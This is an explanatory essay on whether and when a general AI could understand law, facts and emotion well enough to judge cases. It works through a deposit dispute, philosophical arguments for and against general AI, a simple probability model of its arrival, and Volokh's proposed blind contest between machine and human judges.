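# Whether and when a general AI could understand law, facts and human emotion

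## What does the question mean, and what would count as understanding?

Judges already consult software when they set bail, and lawyers use artificial intelligence (AI) for research, summaries and drafts. A larger question is whether a machine could do the judge's own work, which includes finding the law that applies, deciding what happened, dealing properly with the people in the room, and giving a decision with reasons. Many lawyers and legal scholars think a machine may one day do all this as a good human judge does, but not soon. Their answer covers both what is possible and when, and it usually rests on an unstated view of what it takes to understand a case.

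### A dispute over a deposit

In an invented dispute, a tenant moves out of a flat after four years and her landlord keeps her deposit. The local statute gives a landlord 30 days to return the deposit or send a list of deductions, and a landlord who misses the deadline cannot deduct anything. He may deduct for damage but not for reasonable wear. On day 29 the landlord e-mails a list with one item, the living-room carpet. His photographs show a dark stain the size of a dinner plate. Hers, which she says she took on the day she left, show a faint grey patch in the same place. At the hearing she cries, contradicts herself about when she took the pictures, and says that without the money she cannot pay the deposit on her next home.

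The 30-day limit is what lawyers call a rule. It fixes the result in advance, and applying it only requires counting days. "Reasonable wear" is a standard, which leaves the result to judgment. No number of square centimetres separates wear from damage, so the judge has to consider the carpet's age and what people generally expect of a carpet after four years of use.

Rules do not always stay easy. Suppose the landlord sent his e-mail to an address that the tenant had told him she no longer used, and she read it on day 34. Did he "send" the list in time? Competent lawyers could disagree, and when they disagree because the law does not settle the answer, they have a hard case. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart placed such cases in the "penumbra" of a law, outside its settled "core", and held that a judge deciding them must look to social purposes. Ronald Dworkin, his best-known critic, asked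 two things of any reading of the law: how well it fits the existing legal sources, and how attractive it is as a matter of justice. The law professor Joshua Davis (2019), in *Artificial Wisdom?*, thinks that computers may someday outdo people at judging fit. He doubts that they can judge the justice of a reading. Even theorists who keep morality out of the content of law, he notes, accept that a judge who applies a standard such as unreasonableness may have to make a moral judgment. (Wear on a carpet is a tame example, probably closer to custom than to morals.)

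Predicting a decision is also different from making one. In *Law Without Mind*, Davis (2018) imagined a program that predicts legal outcomes better than the most experienced attorney, and named it Hercules after Dworkin's ideal interpreter. Hercules might predict that seven in ten judges would side with the tenant in the dispute about the e-mail. The judge hearing the case must still decide it, and Davis thinks that decision may require moral judgment.

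Before applying this law, the judge must establish how bad the stain was. Fact-finding means using documents, objects and witnesses to decide what happened. Here it means comparing two sets of photographs, perhaps taken in different light, asking whether anyone else entered the flat after the tenant left, and deciding how far to believe two people who each want the money.

The tenant's distress bears on that last point, because she could be confusing dates because she is lying or only because she is upset. To tell which, the judge needs cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what another person feels. Affective empathy is sharing the feeling. A judge who shares the tenant's fear may treat her more gently, but may also side with her about the carpet's condition, even though her fear is irrelevant to it.

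Legal formalists say that judges decide cases by applying legal rules, while legal realists say that fairness, sympathy and circumstance also influence them. In *Judge v robot?* (2018), the Australian law professor Tania Sourdin lists influences that formalism leaves out, including the time of day, when the judge last ate, how many decisions the judge has already made, and the attractiveness of the people involved. She adds that it is unknown how strongly these affect judges. The public seems to want both kinds of judge. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* (2026) describes a wish for neutral processors of facts and law, but also for someone with a conscience who will balk when the correct result is unacceptable.

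The schools imply different requirements for a machine. If formalism is right, a system that applied rules reliably would have most of what it needs. If realism is right, a machine would need some equivalent of sympathy where sympathy belongs to good judging, but it might do better without sympathy or hunger where they distort judging. The realist Jerome Frank called judges "incurably human". Lucy (2023) describes jurists who now say that judges need not be human.

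### What kind of machine

A narrow AI does one kind of task. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the best human players of the board game Go but could not have read a lease. Sourdin describes another narrow program, which learned patterns in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and did nothing but predict the outcomes of cases from their text, with 79% accuracy on average. A general AI, often shortened to AGI, would match capable humans across nearly all intellectual tasks, though forecasters define it more exactly and in different ways. A narrow program could check the landlord's deadline today, but the whole dispute involves statutes, photographs, carpets and people's tears, so the question of a machine judge is closely tied to that of general AI.

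The large language models (LLMs) behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini lie somewhere between the two. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that developers used to train a language program for a single task, such as translation, on examples that people had labelled by hand. An LLM learns from enormous amounts of unlabelled text, with the single objective of predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Given "the landlord must return the", the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Surprisingly, models trained this way could also do a wide range of tasks that nobody had specifically trained them for.

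Developers then train the model further. They show it instructions paired with good responses, reward answers that human raters prefer and, for "reasoning" models, train it to work through a problem in intermediate text before answering. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that these later stages alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so they do more than filter its output. Lin also distinguishes the model from the system people use, which adds instructions, search and other tools. On one genomics test, a model with access to databases scored 0.83, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A machine judge would be a system of this kind, so it would not need to have memorised the deposit statute if it could look the statute up and read it correctly.

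### Three senses of "understand"

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a 2022 survey in which 480 language researchers were asked whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". They split 51% to 49%. The survey didn't define that sense, which may well explain some of the disagreement. Three senses of "understand" matter for law.

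Understanding can mean performance, in the sense that a system understands deposit disputes if it handles them as well as an expert. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines this precisely. Its definition covers every question within some scope and requires, among other things, that the average score of the answers exceed a pass mark such as 0.7. No real test can include every possible deposit dispute, so it has to use a sample. Explanations let that sample cover more cases. "The landlord was in time" answers one question, but adding "because day 29 falls within the 30 days" also gives the answer for every other date.

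Samples can still mislead. Keller and Eisenmann describe a psychological test in which a character finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the person or machine being tested must say what the character believes is inside. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, passed, but it failed when the researcher Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent so that the character could see the popcorn. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared once the text explained what a transparent bag lets a person see. The model is old now, but anyone who tests a machine judge still has to consider that a system that solves a familiar problem may fail a slightly altered one. With that caution, understanding as performance can be measured. It comes in degrees, a system can have it for deadlines but not for carpets, and it makes sense to ask by what date a system will have it.

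Others mean that the answer must come from the right process. Paar (2026), in *404 Justice Not Found*, grants that AI sounds like a judge, and summarises evidence and states the law like one, but holds that judging involves more. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, imagines a "syntax monster" that studies patterns in existing texts and uses them to predict, word for word and without error, the ruling a human judge would have written. Suppose the ruling orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The monster's only true explanation is that certain strings of characters tend to accompany certain others. Tom wanted a reason that could justify the order, which this correlation cannot do. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that every AI that works by correlation has this defect, however good its rulings become. If he is right, better test scores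 will never make such an AI understand law in this sense.

Much then depends on whether a system that learned from correlations must also work by correlation alone. Keller and Eisenmann call it a misconception to infer simple inner workings from a simple training objective. They cite researchers who traced the activity inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model went first from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. This is far simpler than a legal justification, and the tracing method works only for some prompts. Still, the result suggests that researchers can partly inspect how a model reaches an answer, so philosophers need not settle the whole question by argument alone.

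A third group holds that understanding the tenant's fear partly means knowing what fear is like. Lin credits current models with functional understanding in limited domains, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies them the experiential kind. Davis, in his 2019 essay, gives a reason why a court might care about the difference. Legal practice requires moral judgment, moral judgment may require a first-person point of view, and AI may be incapable of having one. He presents this as the beginnings of an argument and leaves each step open to challenge.

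If all three steps hold, then "eventually" is wrong for every part of judging that calls for moral judgment. No test score could show otherwise, since the syntax monster would score just as well. But if a judge can decide about the carpet without any inner life, the machine's lack of one makes no difference to the outcome of the tenant's case, though she may still mind having told her troubles to something that cannot feel them.

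### Three claims in "eventually, not soon"

Whatever "understand" means, there are three separate claims to make about a machine judge: that it can exist, that it will exist by some date, and that courts will use it. Each can be true without the next. A machine judge might be possible but two centuries away, or it might exist next year and a legislature might ban it. Courts might also adopt a system for its low cost even though it understands very little. Sourdin thinks adoption is likely if governments decide on cost and time alone. In England and Wales, a plan for automatic online convictions stalled in 2017 because the legislation behind it stalled, which is little evidence either way about the technology.

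Headlines tend to blur the questions of whether and when. *AI Won't Be Deciding Your Case Anytime Soon* (Moukawsher, 2023) makes a claim about timing in its title, but the reason Moukawsher gives is that judges do not mechanically take facts, apply a law and produce an answer. This is a legal realist point about the nature of judging, and if it rules out machines at all, it does so regardless of the date.

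In *Robojudges*, Davis (2022) separates the claims more clearly than most, asking first whether anyone can build a robotic judiciary and then whether anyone should. On timing, he writes, "We are not there yet and we likely won't be for a while." He thought that getting there would probably require advances including more computing power, programs for natural language and possibly quantum computing. He published this in March 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so at least the item about natural language quickly became dated.

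His view of capability is more durable. Davis (2022), in *Of Robolawyers and Robojudges*, names two breakthroughs that AI would need before it could take on the full range of litigation work. One is abduction, or common sense, which means inferring the most likely explanation for something, such as two photographs that do not match. The other is purposive reasoning, which means forming ends rather than choosing means. He expects major progress in abduction but not in purposive reasoning, and concludes that society might welcome robot lawyers but should resist robot judges. His full position is therefore closer to "fairly soon for some of the work, and perhaps never for the rest" than to "eventually, not soon".

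The legal columnist David Lat expresses a common view in the title of his column, *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*. The "yet" implies a claim about timing, but the column gives no date or technical threshold for when AI could replace judges. The doubts he reports come largely from the law professor Frank Pasquale, who says that AI tools do not reason and cannot feel, and so cannot appreciate the gravity of passing sentence. Those objections concern process and experience, while Lat's own proposal concerns use. He suggests that courts could try AI in minor cases if all parties consent, with a right of appeal to a human judge. He had a traffic ticket to contest at the time and would have accepted a "judge-bot" for it immediately, so his "yet" did not apply to traffic tickets.

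Other lawyers emphasize different issues. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, wrote that robot judges suddenly seemed "plausible—even imminent", and worried about what they would do to discretionary moral judgment in the courts. A contributor to the legal newspaper Daily Journal treats AI's capability as settled and asks only how far people will allow it. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* reports on a panel of experts who agreed that language models should not have the final word in a dispute, at least for now. One of them, the law clerk Joel Erickson, thought there was "probably a chance" that a future AI with a more human-like design could read texts as ordinary people do, but he gave no date.

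Sourdin makes all three claims, and her answers differ. On use, her answer to whether technology will replace judges is "Arguably not, or at least not initially", partly because so many factors go into a judicial decision and partly because judges also manage cases, settle them and educate the public. She is bolder about capability. She argues from successes such as AlphaGo that a machine could learn to apply legislation and case law to facts, but a board game with fixed rules and a clear winner is weak evidence for a conclusion about law. She also discusses John Searle's objection that computers manipulate symbols without grasping their meaning, and infers that it will be "some time" before they truly duplicate human thinking. But Searle's objection concerns what a program is, so the passage of time does not weaken it. In her conclusion she turns to whether AI *should* replace judges, rather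 than whether it could. Unlike Davis and Lat, she also gives a timeframe that readers can check. In 2018 she judged a more sophisticated "Judge AI" probable within the next decade, which ends in 2028.

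## Is there good reason to expect general AI eventually?

Few of the lawyers who say "eventually" give an argument for it. The best-known argument comes from philosophy and computer science. Human brains are physical objects, and they already do the thinking that judging requires. So at least one kind of physical system can read a statute, compare photographs of a carpet and notice that a witness is frightened. On this argument, there is no obvious reason why only systems made of living cells should be able to do these things.

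### The argument from physical possibility

Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a computer could imitate a person well enough to fool someone questioning it in writing. Critics argued that machines have limits that human minds do not, because Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Turing replied that nobody had shown human minds to be free of similar limits. He proposed building a thinking machine by starting with something like a child's mind and educating it. He expected machines eventually to compete with people in every purely intellectual field.

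The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the case premise by premise. He defines AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and argues as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
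4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Emulating a brain here means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest.

Chalmers supports the first premise from biology, since every other organ appears to be a machine in this sense. For the second, he cites the steady growth of neuroscience and claims that a computer could simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes. The third is nearly true by definition, because he measures intelligence here by behaviour alone. Someone who thinks understanding requires experience can therefore accept his conclusion and still deny that the machine would understand anything.

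Older critics of AI attacked the idea that the brain works like a digital computer. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, holds that the brain depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that his argument doesn't require the machine to be a digital computer. If brains exploit unusual physics, engineers might build a device that exploits it too. An opponent could still object that something non-physical helps to drive the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence that anything non-physical affects neurons in a way no machine could copy. He adds that the matter is not entirely settled.

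Chalmers's other argument, which does not depend on copying a brain, is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. An opponent can reply that evolution needed an enormously complex history or an enormous amount of luck. Luck is hard to rule out, because any creature that asks how easily intelligence evolves must live on a planet where it did evolve, even if only one planet in a trillion is like that. Our existence therefore shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but it is poor evidence that it does so easily. Chalmers also mentions machine learning, in which developers build an initial system and a learning algorithm, and the system then learns from experience. This is close to Turing's proposal, and it is roughly how companies now make large language models.

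The claim that brains are physical is much better supported than the claim that people will reproduce what brains do. Chalmers himself was cautious about the second claim, writing in 2010 that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

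Chalmers's AI might also fall short of a machine judge, because it would only have to match an average human, who would not decide the deposit case very well. An emulation of a good judge's brain would close the gap. Otherwise the machine's makers would have to improve on their first human-level AI. Chalmers thinks they could if they had used learning or artificial evolution, since they could refine the method and run it for longer. Refining an emulation would help only up to a point, after which a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer. Chalmers also warns that a measure of intelligence might track the ability to calculate better than it tracks wisdom.

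### Can anyone model a mind?

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have argued for years that general AI is impossible. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that a general AI would have to reproduce what people do in dialogue, but a program can only run a mathematical model, and no mathematical model can capture that behaviour. They later extended the argument to the whole mind. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they say the best a computer could do is like a weather forecast, which is a partial emulation of the weather.

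Landgrebe and Smith's latest statement, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), rests on a distinction between logic systems and complex systems. Explicit equations capture the behaviour of a logic system. A complex system, in their sense, keeps evolving, depends on its context, never settles into equilibrium and has no fixed set of possible states. They hold that a human being in a social environment is a complex system, that mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, and that intelligence depends on the whole system working. In their view, more computing power would not help, because the computer would still lack an adequate model.

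The main mathematical idea here is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over time for one case matches the average over many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith take a non-ergodic example from Ole Peters's work in economics. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who starts with $100, wins once and loses once has $90, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, a few enormous winners have raised the average to roughly $13,000, while a typical player has about 50 cents, so the average is almost no help in predicting what will happen to that player.

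Machine learning has a related weakness. A learning program adjusts itself to make few errors on a sample of past cases, but its makers can expect few errors on future cases only if those come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep producing new kinds of situations. For example, a program trained on thousands of deposit disputes might not stay accurate if landlords started to fit carpets that record every spill.

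They use the same reasoning against a theorem that enthusiasts for neural networks like to cite. The theorem establishes that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. As they correctly point out, it does not establish that training will find the right network, and it assumes a fixed function to approximate. (Chalmers does not rely on it.)

They are materialists, but they question the argument from physical possibility. They call it an unproven conjecture that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system. Even if the conjecture is true, they say, a simulation needs the right equations and starting conditions. For a brain, this would mean specifying the quantum state of about 10^26 interacting particles, plus the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They also say that even a perfect simulation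 of one brain would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment.

The point about starting conditions counts against the most literal version of Chalmers's second premise, which relies on emulating the brain particle by particle. It counts less against learning and evolution, since neither relies on a complete description of a brain. The point about a single path seems weak, because a court needs a decision in the case before it, and a faithful copy of one good judge would supply that without predicting anything about society.

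Landgrebe and Smith also say that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. This concession is awkward for their argument because a brain, too, has only its inherited structure and past experience to go on, so at least one physical system copes with new kinds of situation without a complete model of them. They would presumably answer that a brain does not run a mathematical model at all, whereas a computer can do nothing else. The dispute then depends on whether an incomplete model could be good enough.

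The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, thinks general AI might be possible. He was replying to the book in which Landgrebe and Smith first set out their full argument, and he objects that they demand perfection. For instance, they want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, when the sensible comparison is with human drivers, who also crash. Every model leaves things out, including the models in people's heads, and a creature that tried to take in everything could not act. Rapaport thinks a machine only has to get within the range of human ability, and it may do so in a different way from the brain. The judge in the deposit case, for example, is considered intelligent despite having a very incomplete model of the tenant.

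He also separates two meanings of the claim that complex systems "cannot" be fully modelled. It could mean that nobody currently knows how to do it (the epistemic sense) or that no method ever could (the logical sense). Computer science has proofs of the logical kind. The best known, on the halting problem, shows that no program can decide, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Rapaport finds no such proof in the book. He finds many statements about existing mathematics and an appeal to the physicists Heisenberg and Feynman, who according to Landgrebe and Smith ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Rapaport suggests that physicists before Newton might have said the same about calculus. He also notes that a textbook Landgrebe and Smith cite on complex systems describes them as algorithmic.

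The 2026 essay partly supports him. Landgrebe and Smith still describe general AI as mathematically impossible, but when they answer the argument from physics, they accept that simulation in principle is compatible with the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models". This is a claim about what people will ever manage to find out. It could be true, but it is harder to establish than a theorem, and every partial model that works better than its predecessor is some evidence against it. Language models are an obvious example. Landgrebe and Smith count them as partial models, computable for purposes such as mostly correct syntax, but deny that partial models add up to a mind. Rapaport does not show that partial models will ever become good enough. He treats how much of cognition a computer can reproduce as an open research question.

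Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the test results that people cite against them. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems on which leading models scored near 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model often failed and finding material flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI also found that several developers' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Leaked solutions raise scores, while tests that reject correct programs lower them. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a broken test does not show that an ability is missing, and that models still have some success on tests designed to resist leaks. But they predict that machines will fail on constantly renewed tests containing material absent from their training. That prediction can be tested, unlike the claim that no machine will ever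 have general intelligence.

### Can anyone learn a mind from data?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is computation, and therefore that some possible program would behave like a human. They claim to prove that finding such a program by learning from data is intractable.

In computing, a problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. If n is 100, a method that needs n² steps takes 10,000 steps, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes more than 10^30, which no future computer is likely to make practical. Van Rooij and colleagues show that their learning problem is NP-hard, which means that a tractable method for it would also yield tractable methods for a large family of problems that nearly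 all computer scientists think have none.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of pairs, each consisting of a situation s and something a human might do in it, b. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has yet invented. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

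Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of possible behaviours and B_s is the set of human-like ones in situation s. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat 1% by a margin, ε(n), that does not shrink too quickly as situations become more complex. She doesn't have to succeed every time, so long as her chance of success is not negligible.

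The proof is by contradiction and uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, a solver receives strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1. The solver is promised that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and must say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable. Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a tractable learning method. Someone could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", then test the program it produced on fresh samples. If that program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist. If repeated attempts failed, there would almost certainly be none. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so she cannot have such a method.

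Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human until someone tests it rigorously. They extend this conclusion to broad abilities such as language and reasoning, and argue that building a mind in pieces would not avoid it. They mainly dispute the claim that general AI is inevitable and near. But if the theorem applied to real machine learning, it would also cast doubt on whether general AI will ever arrive, because the computation required grows exponentially and a few extra centuries of computing would do little to meet it.

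Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof would also rule out learning tasks that are known to be learnable. Every step still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images, yet programs learned to classify ImageNet years ago. The proof would also make it intractable to learn whether a picture is brighter or darker than a fixed level, which is trivial.

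He traces the error to D, which stands for the distribution of human behaviour in the informal story but for any distribution a computer can sample efficiently in the proof. A method that learns human behaviour need not work on arbitrary strings and labels, so it need not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the contradiction disappears. Human behaviour is highly structured. Someone choosing a chess move, for example, nearly always obeys the rules of chess. A cryptographic hash function, by contrast, scrambles its input so thoroughly that a learner can't detect any pattern in the output. The theorem establishes that no tractable method can learn everything, including patterns like the hash function's. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are unlearnable.

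Guerzhoy thinks anyone trying to repair the proof would first have to define human-like behaviour mathematically, which nobody has done. They might instead look for some part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn, but such parts tend to be uninteresting. For example, no program can learn to predict the messages of a person who encrypts them with a secret random key, but no human judge could either. A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning system's built-in tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. Some networks learn images well because their design suits the structure of images, and a suitable design for human behaviour might exist too.

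Guerzhoy's objection looks decisive against the proof as published. He does not claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown general AI to be inevitable. Human behaviour might still be intractable to learn for a reason the proof does not capture. Legal decisions at least seem closer to chess moves than to hash functions, since statutes and precedents constrain them, but this analogy does not prove that they are tractable to learn.

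### Optimism about the long run

If nobody has shown a barrier, is that enough to expect general AI? Long-run technological optimists think so. Their view is that people will reach any capability with no known barrier if technical progress goes on for long enough. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. No known law of nature or theorem rules the capability out.
2. Technical progress will continue for as long as it takes.
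3. People will go on wanting the capability and working towards it.
4. Sustained effort eventually achieves anything that nothing rules out.

The arguments so far support the first premise reasonably well, but the last premise is weak. No known law of physics forbids a crewed flight to another star, but that is little reason to expect one. Progress can level off short of a goal, or the goal can cost more than anyone will ever pay. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor on this point: "possible in principle bakes no bread." Optimists also go from "no known barrier" to "no barrier", which mirrors the mistake that Rapaport finds in Landgrebe and Smith, who infer from present ignorance that people will never succeed.

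The case for expecting general AI eventually is stronger than for many other imaginable technologies, such as flight to the stars, although it isn't proof. Brains show that a physical system can be intelligent while using a modest amount of energy and fitting inside a skull. People also have strong commercial reasons to keep trying to build general AI.

Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell's essay *From the printing press to the singularity* draws on the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. He predicts that machine intelligence will surpass the smartest humans in the not-so-distant future, and that people will merge with AI through connections to the brain around 2045. Dominguez Braswell is convinced that a revolution is under way and will reshape the role of judges. She supports this with successes in medicine, including a warning system credited with lowering sepsis deaths by about 20%, and calls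 AI's future uses almost limitless. She then describes how courts adapted to the printing press and the Industrial Revolution.

Her advice that judges should learn about AI now is sensible whether or not Kurzweil is right, but the examples support his forecast less well. A program that spots sepsis is a narrow AI, and people could build many of those without getting a general one. The printing press and the factory show how courts respond to a technology that has arrived, which isn't evidence that another will arrive. Anyone looking for historical precedents will also find the inventions that worked more easily than the ones that didn't. Kurzweil's merger would change the question too, since a judge with an implant is still partly human.

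Optimists also have a fair complaint that critics judge what future systems will be able to do by what present systems can do, which the British legal-technology writer Richard Susskind calls technological myopia. For example, ChatGPT made part of Davis's 2022 list of missing technologies out of date within months. It would be the same mistake to say that a machine will never judge a case because today's chatbots invent citations. But the complaint doesn't apply to arguments about all possible systems, which include the central arguments of Landgrebe and Smith and of van Rooij and colleagues. It also gives no positive reason to expect success, since critics who underestimated one technology may not be underestimating the next.

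Another difficulty is that waiting cannot refute the prediction that general AI will arrive eventually. If there is no general AI in 2045, Kurzweil's forecast about merging with it will have failed, but someone who said only "eventually" could still hold to that prediction in 2500. The prediction can still be tested in other ways, since a sound proof of impossibility would refute it and a working machine would confirm it, but a lawyer who believes it has not committed to a date that a court could plan around.

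### How much does "eventually" say about "when"?

A simple model makes the gap between the two questions visible. Let q be the chance that general AI is impossible, whether because physics forbids it or because nobody could ever find a workable design. If it is possible, let h be the chance that it arrives in any given year, provided that it hasn't arrived already. The chance of waiting T years without seeing it is then (1 − h)^T, so the overall chance that it arrives within T years is

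P(by year T) = (1 − q)(1 − (1 − h)^T).

The inputs in the following table are invented. They illustrate how the formula behaves and are not estimates of anything.

| Chance that it is impossible (q) | Yearly chance otherwise (h) | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 15% | 69% | 80% |
| 20% | 10% | 52% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 2% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 33% | 50% | 50% |

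In the top row, h is 2% and q is 20%. Raising h to 10% lifts the ten-year figure from 15% to 52%, but the hundred-year figure only from 69% to 80%. Raising q to 50% instead lowers the ten-year figure by six points and the hundred-year figure by 26. The ten-year figure therefore depends mostly on h. Over a long enough period h stops mattering, because general AI will have arrived if it is possible at all, and the figure settles at 1 − q.

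Two people can therefore give general AI the same chance of arriving eventually but very different chances of arriving soon. Everyone in the first two rows thinks it 80% likely in the end. Someone who agrees with that figure but sets h at 0.1% should give it less than a 1% chance within ten years and about 8% within a hundred. Philosophical arguments about barriers mostly bear on q. Landgrebe and Smith put q at or very near 100%, and Rapaport's reply, if it succeeds, lowers it without showing by how much. These arguments are little help in estimating h, which depends on how fast research is moving and how far it has to go.

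Chalmers's opinions from 2010 fit the model fairly well. If q is again 20%, an h of about 1.1% gives an even chance of human-level AI within 90 years and about a 22% chance within 30. He could therefore have consistently thought it more likely than not this century and also have been surprised if it arrived by 2040.

The model is crude, mainly because it keeps h, the yearly chance, constant. Research builds on earlier research, so the chance may rise. One of Chalmers's defeaters, such as a war or a ban, could push the chance close to zero for decades.

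Still, the formula shows how much a long wait should weaken the belief that general AI will arrive eventually. Suppose that q starts at 20% and 50 years pass without general AI. Someone who had set h at 10% should now think general AI is about 98% likely to be impossible, since at that rate it should have arrived long before. Someone who had set h at 2% should put that likelihood at only about 41%. A believer can avoid even that increase by lowering h after each disappointment and leaving q alone, and others can detect this only if the believer gave a figure or a date at the start.

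## Does judging a case need something that no machine can have?

Several legal scholars think judging requires something that good performance cannot supply. If they are right, general AI might be possible and still be unfit to judge. They would object even to a machine whose rulings nobody could tell apart from those of a good human judge. This section begins with a scholar who would give that machine the job.

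### A blind contest for judges

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Eugene Volokh (2019) proposes testing machine judges in a blind competition against human ones. He names it after John Henry, the railway labourer of American legend who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average judges each write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do. It doesn't have to beat the best judge, since no court system can fill every post with someone that good. The standard is higher for higher courts, so a program would have to match experienced appellate judges to qualify for the Supreme Court.

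Volokh would first let such a program draft opinions for human judges. If they almost never had to correct its drafts, he would promote it to judge, provided its makers could protect it from hackers and from litigants who had discovered its glitches. He compares this to a law firm that checks an associate's briefs for some years, then makes her a partner and stops checking. In 2019 he acknowledged that programs might never be able to write persuasive legal arguments of any complexity. He also thought the United States should amend its Constitution before letting a program serve as a regular federal judge.

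For each possible result, his machine would write the most persuasive opinion it could and estimate how likely that opinion was to persuade. It would then adopt the result whose opinion it rated most likely to persuade. In the dispute about the landlord's e-mail to a disused address, it would write one opinion for the tenant and one for the landlord. If it estimated that 70% of experienced readers would accept the tenant's and 55% would accept the landlord's, the tenant would win.

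Volokh tests for persuasion because people disagree about which rulings are fair, wise or correct, and a single reader may find several of them defensible. The dispute about the e-mail has no agreed right answer, but each member of the panel can say whether an opinion convinced her that its result was right. Volokh requires actual agreement with the result, since lawyers often praise the craft of an argument that has not persuaded them. He thinks a reader who keeps agreeing with a judge's results cannot sensibly call that judge bad at judging. He would not use persuasion to test fact-finding when the right answer is known, and would instead use cases in which the organisers already know what happened, perhaps because decisive evidence turned up later.

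He acknowledges that many people distrust persuasion. He relies on the panel of retired judges as a safeguard, because they have spent decades resisting skilled advocates and should recognise an improper appeal to emotion. If they still accept an opinion's reasoning, he suggests, we need nothing more from its author.

### Persuasive and right

When Volokh wrote, IBM's Project Debater had just argued in public against a champion debater and, in his judgment, had not won. Current systems do better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), online participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics,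 had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI raised it by about 21 pence.

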